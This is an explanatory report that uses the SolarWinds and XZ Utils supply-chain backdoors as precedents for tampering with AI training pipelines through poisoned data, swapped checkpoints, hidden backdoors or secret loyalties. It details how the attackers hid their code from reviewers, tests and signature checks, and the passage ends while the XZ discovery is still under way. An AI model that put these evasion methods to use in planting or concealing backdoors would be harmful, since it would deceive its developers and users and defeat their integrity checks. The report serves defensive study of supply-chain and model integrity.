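# Software build-pipeline compromises as precedents for tampering with AI model training

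## How source code becomes a release and how data becomes a model

Most programs reach their users through a build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into the program people install. In a build-pipeline compromise, someone alters the program during those steps, so that users get malicious code from a supplier they have good reason to trust. The two best-known compromises came to light in 2020, at SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and in 2024, in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In both, the malicious code arrived in properly signed releases because the tampering happened inside the process that made them.

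AI developers also run a pipeline, which takes in data, code and settings and produces a trained model. Someone who tampers with it might give the model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that usually appears only under chosen conditions, or a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed tendency to advance the interests of one person or organisation. The software cases are precedents for such tampering, but neither attacker was an ordinary employee. Outside intruders controlled SolarWinds' build server, and the XZ attacker joined the project under a name nobody had verified. How far the precedents apply also depends on how similar building software is to training a model.

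### From a changed line to an installed program

Suppose a programmer has a small tool that counts the words in a text file, and she wants it to count "well-known" as one word instead of two. She edits a few lines of its source code, the text in which people write and read programs. She can write whatever she likes on her own laptop.

In code review, someone other than the author then examines the change, often before it enters the shared code. At Google, where nearly every change is reviewed, the programmer uploads her edit with a description, and a review tool shows how it differs from the existing code. The reviewer might ask what happens to a word that a hyphen splits across two lines. She revises the code, and the exchange continues until the reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". Google also requires approval from an owner of that part of the code and from someone trained in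 the company's style for the programming language. A team lead who has both roles needs only one colleague's approval, while an intern proposing the same change also needs an owner's.

Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* asks reviewers to read every changed line and check the logic, tests and readability. This kind of review is better at catching honest mistakes than sabotage. Google's reviewers generally defer to the author on design, and Google values understandable code even more than catching bugs. Still, a saboteur has to fool or recruit a colleague to get a change through review. Google built an internal control on that idea, described in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), which prevents any one person from making an unapproved change to code in production. Many projects have no such control, and a volunteer who maintains a tool alone may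 have nobody to review their changes.

After review, a build server (a computer that makes releases) fetches the approved code and its dependencies (libraries that other people wrote). A compiler translates the source into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs, and a script packs the binary with a manual and an installer into one file, the package. The server's administrators, an intruder on the server, or whoever controls a dependency can change the output. A colleague may have reviewed the build script, and automated tests confirm that the tool counts words correctly, but those tests will not detect an extra function that sends files to somebody else's computer. Specialists can work out what a binary does by reverse engineering it, but few people do that to a release that seems to work.

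Before publishing, the project computes the package's hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the text "hello" has a hash beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" has one beginning 185f8db3. To create a digital signature, software combines the hash with a private key that only the project holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the key's holder approved exactly this file.

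If someone with a stolen password replaces the word counter on its download site, the user's installer computes a different hash, finds that the signature does not match, and stops. If the intruder instead changes the binary on the build server before signing, the project signs the altered package and the installer accepts it, usually without anyone checking. The installer can use the signature to verify that the file has not changed since signing, but not how it was built.

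Reproducible builds close part of this gap. By the standard wording in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the release bit for bit. A volunteer in another country downloads the word counter's source, uses the same compiler version and settings, and compares her package's hash with the published one. If they agree, the project's server added nothing of its own, unless the same compromised compiler served both builds. If they differ, that proves little at first. The cause may be a timestamp, or the name of the folder in which somebody ran the build, and GNU, in its *Reproducible Builds*, warns that tracking it down can be hard work. Projects therefore have to remove the harmless differences beforehand. When several independent parties then repeat the build and one result deviates, it deserves the suspicion that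 OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* attaches to it. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.)

### Two kinds of tampering

If the programmer herself deliberately adds lines that make the tool leak files, and her reviewer misses them, the volunteer abroad who repeats the build will get the same package, with the same leak and a matching hash.

The declared inputs are what a developer says went into a release (source code) or a model (data, code and settings). Some tampering produces an output that does not match its declared inputs, and repeating the process can expose it. Repetition does not help when the declared inputs are themselves malicious, because it produces the same compromised output. Somebody then has to examine the inputs or catch the product misbehaving. A malicious library on the project's own list of dependencies counts as a malicious input, since everyone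 who rebuilds the program will fetch the same library.

The software industry makes nearly the same distinction. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that grew out of Google's internal controls, separates build integrity from source integrity. Build integrity means that a package is built from the correct, unmodified sources using the producer's own build instructions. Source integrity means that the source reflects what the producer intended. SLSA's list of real attacks classifies SolarWinds as an attack on the build process. It also includes The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose attacker published a version built from something other than the stated source. The proposed remedy is a record of the sources the builder actually used. In another listed attack, a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, redirected money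 to himself, and the proposed remedy is a second reviewer.

SLSA was late to add rules against malicious inputs. An earlier version described an authorised insider making an unauthorised change, but left the problem to a future edition. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025, added the part that covers writing, reviewing and managing source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA judges source integrity by the producer's intent, so a company that wants a backdoor in its own product would meet that standard. SLSA has no remedy for malicious producers of closed-source software, and the same gap would matter for an AI developer whose leadership wanted a secretly loyal model.

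### From web pages to a deployed model

Outsiders can rarely trace a model's development from start to finish. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), many developers release a model's weights but leave out the exact data mix, the filtering steps, the training order or the logs. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The Allen Institute for AI published far more about its Olmo 3 models, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of development, and the team also released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints.

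The team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, repetitive text and pages in languages other than English, leaving 38.8 billion. The team then compared hashes to find and remove exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion. Small classifiers sorted the rest by topic and quality, and the team trained many tiny models on different blends to choose the proportions. After the team added academic papers, program code and mathematics, the final mix had 3.87 billion documents, or 5.93 trillion tokens, the word fragments that software splits text into for a model.

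Many people can change what ends up in such a mix. Anyone can put up a web page that a crawler may collect. Engineers write the filters and set the proportions, and anyone with write access to the storage can alter the files. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to give a model behaviour its developer did not intend. A second engineer can review the filter code just as she would review the word counter, but one person reading a document every second, without sleep, would need about 120 years to read the final Olmo 3 mix. Chaudhuri and colleagues call confident human review of training data expensive or infeasible, and add that datasets often change through cleaning and copying without getting a new version number. Even the mix that the Olmo team published is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled, although Ettinger and colleagues state that it covers every token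 the model trained on.

Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training code measures how far off the prediction was (the loss), then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Olmo 3 processed about 8 million tokens per adjustment, so 5.5 trillion tokens required more than 600,000 adjustments. This took 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors and another 35 days on 1,024, including crashes. For midtraining, the team used 100 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics, code and question-answering, in two parallel runs and merged the results. They then trained the model on long documents.

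Because runs crash, developers save checkpoints. Each is a copy of the weights at one point in training, usually with the optimizer's state (the running figures used to calculate each adjustment). For the first *OLMo* (2024), the institute released more than 500 checkpoints, saved at intervals of 1,000 steps. Someone who swaps a checkpoint file while training is stopped can change the model without touching the data or the code, because the run resumes from the substitute. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend signing every checkpoint when a long job runs on shared machines, but their signing library leaves this off by default because the files are huge and signing slows the job. Many training libraries also let engineers load new data or code into a run in progress, which few build servers would allow.

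Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. Olmo 3 went through the usual three stages, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same stages in the same order for a newer model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The people who write the examples, rank the answers or program the scoring therefore all influence the result. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining mix, so a reviewer can at least check a useful sample of them.

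Turning data into a model takes more human judgement than the word "pipeline" suggests. For supervised fine-tuning, the Olmo team tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment) side by side for 36 hours, then spent half a day evaluating and merging checkpoints before settling on one. Repeating the process exactly would require a record of those choices as well as the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records.

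A second person most often looks at the model itself, or at least its scores, during evaluation. The main Olmo 3 test suite has 43 tasks in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. Scores like these show whether the model got better or worse on average. They would reveal a backdoor only if a test happened to trigger it, and testers can try only a small fraction of possible inputs. The word counter's tests had the same limitation, but people could also read its source code.

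Deployment copies the chosen weights to the servers that answer users' requests, or to a public site for download. Engineers often compress the weights first by rounding them to lower precision, which creates a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. An insider with access to the storage could also overwrite some weights directly. Ordinary hashes and signatures can detect this as well for models as for software packages, but outsiders can check only models they can download, because someone who uses a model through a website never receives the file.

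### Where the two processes match

Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a build, in which the datasets, framework and model code are the sources and dependencies and the model is the package. This comparison works well for identifying where someone could interfere, but less well for checking whether anyone did. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists what jointly determines a trained model's behaviour: the training code, the dataset, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software down to the compiler, the hardware, and the resulting weights. An outsider given only one or two of these cannot confirm that the weights came from the stated procedure.

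Hatta concludes that because nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, the only way to audit one is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. That seems too strong, because evaluation is also a kind of audit, though it can miss tampering. A model would also pass Hatta's check if somebody had poisoned its declared data. Hardly anyone performs this check on a large model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days of training and evaluation for Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour, and a second run will usually produce slightly different weights even without tampering.

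| Software | AI model | How well the pairing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer edits source code | Team gathers and filters data, writes training code | Well for code; weakly for data, much of which comes from strangers |
| Colleague reviews each changed line | Colleague reviews code and samples the data | **Weak:** nobody can read billions of documents |
| Server compiles and packages | Cluster runs pretraining and post-training | **Weak:** a build is cheap to repeat, while developers rarely repeat training |
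| Binary | Weights and checkpoints | **Weak:** specialists can reverse-engineer a binary, but nobody can read weights as source code |
| Automated tests | Evaluations | Fairly well: both miss behaviour that no test sets off |
| Hash and signature on the package | Hash and signature on the weights | Well |
| User installs the package | Developer deploys the model | Well for downloads; weakly for hosted models, whose users never get the file |

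## The SolarWinds build-server compromise

Businesses and government agencies use SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor and manage their networks. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds shipped Orion updates containing a backdoor that investigators later named SUNBURST. Intruders had put a second program, SUNSPOT, on the company's build server. When the server compiled Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with a version that included the backdoor.

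The attackers came from outside SolarWinds. According to MITRE's *SolarWinds Compromise*, the US and UK governments attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service in April 2021. Nobody has established how the attackers first got in. In a May 2021 update, SolarWinds named three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or deception, such as a phishing email. The company also found that the attackers had used compromised login details to reach its development systems and email.

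With those logins, the intruders could probably pass as staff on the company's computers. A malicious administrator could have tampered with the build server, which SolarWinds trusted, in the same way and with less effort. But there is no sign that any employee helped, so the case offers no evidence about how likely employees are to try.

### From first access to the backdoored updates

Most summaries start the story in September 2019. That was the earliest suspicious activity investigators had found when the company published SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* in January 2021, and Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, gave the day as 4 September. Four months later SolarWinds moved the date back. It had found evidence of access for at least nine months before October 2019, which means since about January of that year. January 2019 is also the date in GAO's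 *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of the US Congress.)

The attackers used the time to study the company. They read some employees' email and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained Orion's source code, although the company could not recover their contents.

In October 2019 SolarWinds released a version of Orion with changes the attackers had inserted to test whether they could get code into a build. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) calls this a "dry run". The release did not yet contain the backdoor. It went out to customers, and apparently nobody noticed that it differed from the source code SolarWinds' programmers had written. The attackers could reasonably conclude that a more harmful change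 would also get through.

The copy of SUNSPOT that investigators recovered has a timestamp of 20 February 2020, the day SolarWinds says the attackers began inserting the SUNBURST backdoor into Orion. Customers could download the affected updates from late March to early June. The attackers removed SUNBURST from the company's systems in June, so later releases did not contain it. SolarWinds did not learn of the compromise until December. Ramakrishna (2021), who had become SolarWinds' chief executive that January, told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that only three versions of Orion contained SUNBURST and that investigators had found nothing similar in 16 others.

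### How SUNSPOT changed the build

CrowdStrike, a security firm helping SolarWinds investigate, analyzed the SUNSPOT program and published its findings in *SUNSPOT*. Much of the program's design served to avoid attention, with different precautions to hide it from different people.

SUNSPOT ran from a scheduled task whenever the server started, and some of its features helped hide it from administrators. Its filename, taskhostsvc.exe, resembled that of a normal Windows component. It kept an encrypted log in the temporary folder, in a file that seemed to belong to VMware, a widely used brand of virtual-machine software, so an administrator glancing through the folder would have had little reason to open it. The encryption key also appears in several popular video games. CrowdStrike thinks the attackers may have picked it for that reason, since a virus scanner that searched for the key would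 raise false alarms about the games.

SUNSPOT checked every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that runs a compilation. It checked this often because it had to change the source file before the compiler read it. When MsBuild appeared, SUNSPOT read the tool's memory to find out which project was being built, and continued only if it was Orion. This kept SUNSPOT from interfering with builds of SolarWinds' more than 70 other products, where it could have caused errors for no benefit.

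SUNSPOT then computed the MD5 hash of InventoryManager.cs, one of Orion's source files, and compared it with a value that the attackers had stored in advance. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file since then, the hashes would not have matched, and SUNSPOT would have left the file alone and let the server produce a clean release. Otherwise, the attackers' replacement, which was based on the old version, might not have fitted the rest of Orion, and the build might have failed. SUNSPOT also decrypted its replacement file and checked that file's hash, in case the decryption had failed. Both checks hid the intrusion from Orion's developers, who would have looked into a broken build.

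If both hashes matched, SUNSPOT saved the original file as InventoryManager.bk and put the malicious version in its place under the original name. The compiler then translated it along with the rest of the code. Compilers often print warnings about questionable code, such as a variable that the program never uses, and a new warning about a file that no programmer had touched might have made a developer curious. The attackers therefore placed their additions between an instruction that turns compiler warnings off and one that turns them back on, which kept warnings about the added code out of the build log that developers might read.

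After MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original InventoryManager.cs and deleted the backup. A developer who inspected the file could therefore have caught the swap only during the build.

The attackers could stop SUNSPOT by creating a particular marker in the server's memory. SUNSPOT would then finish any swap in progress and exit. Killing the program mid-swap instead could have left the source half-altered and caused the kind of build error that developers investigate.

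The malicious source code was also inconspicuous. The attackers added a few lines to an existing Orion function, and these lines started SUNBURST in the background and discarded any error in starting it. The code had no comments and only generic names. CrowdStrike concluded that the attackers had probably cleaned it before putting it into SUNSPOT, presumably leaving investigators with fewer clues about who wrote it.

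### Why review, testing and signing did not stop it

Code review could not have caught SUNBURST, because the attackers never changed the shared source code. SolarWinds reported this almost immediately, in a filing to the US financial regulator on 14 December 2020. In the filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020), the company traced the problem to its build system and said the repository did not contain the malicious code. Krebs on Security's statement that the intruders injected the backdoor into Orion's source code is true only of the temporary copy on the build server.

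Outsiders have to take some of this on trust, because Orion is closed-source and they cannot inspect its repository. SolarWinds also had legal and commercial reasons to present the attack as something no company could have prevented, and CrowdStrike was working with SolarWinds. But the way SUNSPOT worked is good evidence for the company's account that the backdoor was not in the repository. Attackers who had already added the backdoor to the shared source code would have had no use for a program that inserts it during a build and then removes it. CrowdStrike also published SUNSPOT's hash and a set of detection rules, so other companies could search their own servers for it.

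Testing was also unlikely to catch the tampering. The build succeeded, and Orion still monitored networks correctly. GAO found that the malicious file stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation. A tester who tried the update for a few days would have seen Orion behave normally.

*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes SUNBURST as an altered version of a digitally signed Orion plugin, SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll. The attackers changed the plugin before SolarWinds signed it, so they did not need to steal the signing key. Ramakrishna told the Senate committee that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate".

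He also promised new checks that compiled releases match their source code. The October test and the three backdoored versions had all reached customers without anyone noticing a mismatch. SUNBURST was in the compiled releases but not in the declared source code, so comparing the two was the most direct way to find it. SolarWinds later began building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results.

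### How many customers the attackers reached

The figure of 18,000 victims often given in news reports comes from SolarWinds' own records and counts customers who downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. The number who installed it is therefore lower than 18,000, but SolarWinds did not say by how much. GAO wrote in a 2021 article that nearly 18,000 customers had received a compromised update, but its 2022 report more carefully used the words "could have received".

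SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, or about one for every 180 downloads at most. It based the estimate on a sample of DNS data, the records that computers leave when they look up internet addresses. The estimate comes from the company whose product was at fault, and the 2022 GAO report attributes it to SolarWinds without offering a separate count. SolarWinds said it was consistent with estimates from the US government and other researchers. The Washington Times (2021), reporting on a Senate hearing that February, gave slightly higher numbers of nine federal agencies and 100 companies compromised. GAO also reports nine compromised agencies, citing a National Security Council official.

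The attackers deliberately broke into only some of the networks that had downloaded SUNBURST. After its dormant period, the malware collected information about the system it was on and tried to contact the attackers' servers. The attackers then decided which customers to pursue. They installed more malware, including a program called Teardrop, on networks they wanted to explore further. Investigators had found Teardrop at the Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments by January 2021, according to Krebs on Security. GAO describes the chosen victims as customers of high intelligence value and the main purpose as espionage, but adds that the same access would have allowed much more destructive operations.

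Being selective also helped the attackers stay hidden. If they had broken into thousands of networks, many more security teams would have had a chance to detect them. Security teams at the few networks they did enter had less evidence than usual, because the attackers ran the operation through servers in the United States and made their traffic look legitimate.

### The missed warnings and the discovery

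After the attack was discovered, SolarWinds reviewed its support records and identified two earlier customer inquiries about suspicious activity that it believed might have been related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. It received the second in November 2020 and again did not find the malicious code. In January 2021, SolarWinds said it was still investigating the possible link.

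It did not name either customer. One customer, the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described such a contact, though its report may not be one of the two. On 29 September 2020 the company's Orion server looked up an internet address belonging to the attackers. Six days later the server connected again and downloaded a new piece of malware, which the company's security software blocked. Palo Alto Networks took the server off its network, investigated and told SolarWinds what it had seen. It concluded that the attack had failed and treated it as an isolated incident.

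By then, an engineer following up such a complaint would have found no backdoor in the repository, which had never contained it, or in the latest release, because the attackers had removed it from the build environment in June. The evidence was in the signed plugins from the spring, and to find it, the engineer would have had to decompile one and compare it with the source code.

FireEye, a security firm that also used Orion, discovered the compromise. In late November 2020 an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye later told Congress that this is common when a popular new phone comes out, but this time it led the firm to intruders on its own network. In Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, chief executive Kevin Mandia recalls that somebody was getting in the way employees did, except with that second phone. More than 100 FireEye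 employees investigated almost around the clock and eventually traced the intrusion to Orion.

FireEye, a company that specialises in investigating break-ins, found SUNBURST because the attackers went on to break into FireEye itself and set off an alert. It had not been checking Orion updates for tampering, so the backdoor might have stayed secret for much longer if the attackers had left the company alone.

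On 12 December a FireEye executive told SolarWinds' chief executive about the compromise, more than eight months after the first backdoored update. The next day, FireEye published its findings in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive to federal agencies. Microsoft and other companies redirected traffic away from the domain that SUNBURST used, which made the backdoor ineffective.

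Palo Alto Networks blocked part of the attack in October, but neither it nor SolarWinds worked out at the time that the malware came through a signed update. At the Senate hearing in February, Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, complained that neither the government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity effort "or anyone else" had detected the attack before FireEye, which was a little unfair to Palo Alto Networks.

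## The XZ Utils backdoor

Unlike the SolarWinds intruders, who hid from the company's programmers, the XZ attacker became one of the project's two maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a program and publish its releases. Using the name Jia Tan, the attacker did useful work on XZ Utils for more than two years, then published a release containing a backdoor in February 2024. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker run any command without logging in.

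XZ Utils compresses files to about 70% of the size that the older gzip manages. Many other programs use its library, liblzma, often indirectly. For years the whole project depended on one man, Lasse Collin, who maintained it in his own time, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. (LWN is a Linux news site.)

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, dates Jia's first contribution, a small file of settings for text editors, to 29 October 2021. A month later Jia sent a fix for an apparent reproducible-build problem, followed by more patches that Cox considers fine even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first of them in February 2022.

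In April a stranger called Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia's patches was still pending, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May another stranger, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow. He said Jia had been helping him off the list and might have a bigger role in future.

The complaints then got harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote in June. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Kumar accused him of choking the repository. Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's health but said he should hand over one of the two versions to someone else. On 29 June Collin replied that Jia was "practically a co-maintainer already".

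Kumar and Ens were probably fake. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024) adds that some of the accounts used Proton Mail and had encryption keys created on the day of the first post or a few days before. These dates don't prove that the addresses were new, because a user can create a new key for an old address. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the reporters that coincidence was still possible. But Ens returned after almost two years of silence, around the time the backdoor was added, and again asked for faster updates.

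It's harder to know how much the pressure mattered. Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia on 19 May, before the worst of the emails, and Jia's work was a good reason for it. The emails may only have hurried a decision Collin was already close to making.

Jia gained the new rights in steps. Jia joined the project's organisation on GitHub, the site that hosted its code, in October 2022, and by 30 December was merging changes directly into the shared code without anyone else's approval. According to the review notes Collin published on the website of Tukaani, the project's home, Jia signed the label for version 5.4.2 in the repository, but Collin built and signed the archives that people downloaded. This corrects Cox, who writes that Jia built that release in March 2023. Jia's own archives in that series began with 5.4.3. Collin later checked the archives that Jia made before the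 attack and found nothing malicious in them.

Collin's notes go through Jia's commits (recorded changes to the code) month by month, and the most common verdict is "OK". The rest describe issues that could arise with any colleague. For example, Collin fixed a memory leak in one of Jia's tests, and he accepted some additions he thought useless because Jia kept insisting. A reviewer who had read all of these changes in 2023 would have had little reason to distrust Jia.

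Jia now had an insider's rights without having gone through an employer's checks. The case therefore shows how a stranger can work their way into a volunteer project and what they can do from there. It is much weaker evidence about company staff.

### Changes that prepared the way

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for crashes by feeding programs large amounts of unusual input. In March 2023 Jia changed its settings so that bug reports about XZ would go to Jia, which was normal for a new maintainer to do.

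That June, someone using the name Hans Jansen, with no other known presence online, sent patches that used a feature called an indirect function, or ifunc. A library may contain two versions of the same calculation, one of them faster on newer processors. With ifunc, a short piece of code called a resolver picks the version to use as the program starts. Jansen's patches applied this to the checksums that XZ uses to detect damaged files, which was a plausible way to speed up XZ. Collin reworked the code before Jia merged the final version.

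A resolver was useful to the attacker because it can run early. A running program uses a table of addresses to find functions in other libraries, and many programs lock this table soon after they start, for safety. Malicious code in a resolver can run before the table is locked and redirect the program's function calls.

On 7 July 2023 Jia switched ifunc off in the versions of XZ that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying it was incompatible with a tool for catching memory errors. After that, OSS-Fuzz's automated tests didn't cover the mechanism the backdoor would use. Cox thinks the change may have been innocuous on its own. It probably didn't determine whether the backdoor was caught, because the finished backdoor installed itself only in builds of Debian or RPM packages (the two main formats for Linux software), and OSS-Fuzz builds neither.

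Collin dates the first commit that directly prepared for the backdoor to January 2024, and says its code looked very similar to the code next to it. That same month, he renamed one of the source files that the backdoor would later look for. Cox infers that the attacker had already been working on the backdoor for some time, and that Collin had accidentally broken it by tidying up.

After the discovery, people also mistook innocent changes for malicious ones. One was a March 2024 commit that shortened the project's instructions for reporting security bugs. Collin had asked for something like it, and he disagreed with Jia only about how long reporters should keep a bug secret.

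### The two hiding places

On 23 February 2024 Jia added several test files to the public repository. Developers need damaged and unusual files to test a compression tool, and XZ already had a folder of them. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia arrived, many of the files were handmade and no better source existed for them. Two of the new files, bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz and good-large_compressed.lzma, contained the malicious code in compressed and scrambled form.

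These files did nothing by themselves. The code that unpacked them was in the release archive, the compressed bundle of source code that Linux distributions download to build their own packages. (A distribution, such as Debian or Fedora, combines a version of Linux with thousands of programs.) XZ's release archives normally contain files that the repository lacks. These include a script named configure, which adapts the build to each machine, and its supporting files. Developers generate the script with a tool called Autoconf and put these files in the archive so that other people do not have to run Autoconf.

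Jia's archive for version 5.6.0, published on 24 February, included an altered copy of build-to-host.m4, a standard supporting file. The attacker had raised the file's version number from 3 to 30 and updated the copyright year. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) describes the changes as fairly plausible even to someone who compared the file with the original.

When a distribution built its package from this archive, the following happened:

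1. The altered script searched the source folder for a file with a particular pattern of characters and found bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz. It swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores, which repaired the "corrupt" file, and decompressed it into a short script.
2. The short script decompressed the other test file. It repeatedly threw away 1,024 bytes and kept the next 2,048, undid a simple cipher on the last part of what remained, and decompressed that into a much longer script.
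3. The longer script checked that it was on a 64-bit Linux machine with an Intel-type processor, that the build used the standard GNU tools, and that the result would be a Debian or RPM package. If not, it quit without a message and the build produced a clean library. Otherwise it added lines to the Makefile, which holds the instructions for the rest of the build, and scattered them so that nobody would see them together.
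4. During compilation those lines ran the script again. This time it extracted about 88 kilobytes of ready-compiled code from the test file and merged it into liblzma, along with an edited version of one of XZ's own source files.
5. The script deleted its temporary copies.

The XZ script passed its edited version of a source file straight to the compiler, so the file on disk never changed. SUNSPOT had replaced a source file on disk and then restored the original.

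The backdoor targeted SSH, the usual way to log in to a Linux machine remotely. SSH's server program, sshd, does not itself use liblzma, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify it to report to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs on most Linux machines. Systemd's library loaded liblzma, so the modified sshd loaded it too. The backdoor therefore did not reach sshd on distributions that leave it unmodified, such as Arch and Gentoo.

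When a modified sshd started, the resolver ran and the backdoor waited for the system to look up RSA_public_decrypt, a function sshd uses to check a visitor's login key. The backdoor then replaced the function's address with the address of its own code. After that, key-based logins passed through the attacker's code first. Ordinary users could still log in, but someone connecting with the right certificate could make sshd run commands.

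Version 5.6.1, published on 9 March, could also look for further scripts in test files that did not exist yet. The attacker could have updated the backdoor by adding another test file, which suggests they planned to remain a maintainer for a long time.

The case is hard to classify because the backdoor was hidden in two places. The payload was in the declared source code, which anyone could download, but the script that activated it was in the archive and not in the repository. A packager who rebuilt XZ from the same archive would therefore have reproduced the backdoor.

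### What each check could see

| Check | Payload in the test files | Altered build script | Backdoor in the finished library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the repository | Yes, as unreadable bytes | No | No |
| Running XZ's tests | Yes, as samples to decompress | No | Unlikely, since compression still worked |
| Comparing archive with repository | No, the files match | Yes, among other extra files | No |
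| Checking the archive's signature | No, the signature is valid | No, the signature is valid | No |
| Measuring logins or memory use | No | No | Yes |

Nobody had to approve the test files before they were added. If Collin had opened them, he would have seen what looked like compressed data, some of it damaged, in a folder meant for such data. XZ's tests probably did use the files, since Collin points out that the test script automatically tries to decompress every sample in the folder. Andres Freund, who discovered the backdoor, wrote that the tests did not use them in version 5.6.0, but he may have meant that no test needed these two in particular. A decompression test would not have found the hidden code.

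Collin did check Jia's releases. He noticed that the compressed copy of version 5.4.4 Jia uploaded was too large and that the archive for 5.4.5 had wrong file permissions. Jia had most likely run the wrong command but would not admit it. Collin therefore compared the archive with one he had built on his own machine, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 should have revealed the altered build script.

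Collin seems to have missed one piece of sabotage in readable text. On 28 February, a change to XZ's build files introduced a stray dot at the start of a line. The build used a tiny test program to check whether the machine supported Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can do. The dot made the test program invalid, so the check always failed and XZ went without that protection. The repository lists Collin as the committer, and he saw no sign that anyone had forged his name on commits. Cox suspects that Collin missed the dot. Cox could not work out what the attacker wanted from this change, which did not affect the SSH backdoor.

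Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown that build-to-host.m4 was an extra file, but every release had similar extra files. In February Jia had added the filename to the repository's list of files to ignore. Collin considers that entry correct, because the standard tools create the file together with several similar ones. To see the problem, someone would have had to compare Jia's copy with the official version line by line.

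Signatures gave no protection, even though nobody had stolen a key. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), states that Jia created and signed the malicious archives, and that any archive with Collin's signature came from Collin. SolarWinds had signed its backdoored plugin without knowing what was in it, whereas the XZ attacker signed the malicious archives knowingly. A packager who checked the signature on 5.6.0 would have learned, correctly, that an official maintainer had approved it.

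### How Freund found it

Gentoo users reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 came out, although the cause was apparently an ordinary bug in the new ifunc code. From 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that monitors how a program uses memory, reported errors on Red Hat's distributions. The errors pointed to the function through which the backdoor started.

Jia responded to them on 8 March by committing a supposed fix that did not work. The next day Jia replaced the two test files with versions containing corrected hidden code, saying that the originals came from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce. Jia had committed two genuine fixes for the real ifunc bug a few days earlier, which made all this more believable.

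The attacker also had reason to hurry. On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the backdoor off from sshd, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that this had sped up the attack. The proposal can't explain the release of 5.6.0, which came five days earlier, but systemd developers had mentioned the idea in late January, and the attacker may have seen it then.

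Meanwhile, Jia was pressing Richard Jones of Red Hat to include the new version in Fedora 40. On 25 March Hans Jansen returned and asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and several other accounts with no history supported him. Debian adopted it two days later. On 28 March Jia made the same request to Ubuntu.

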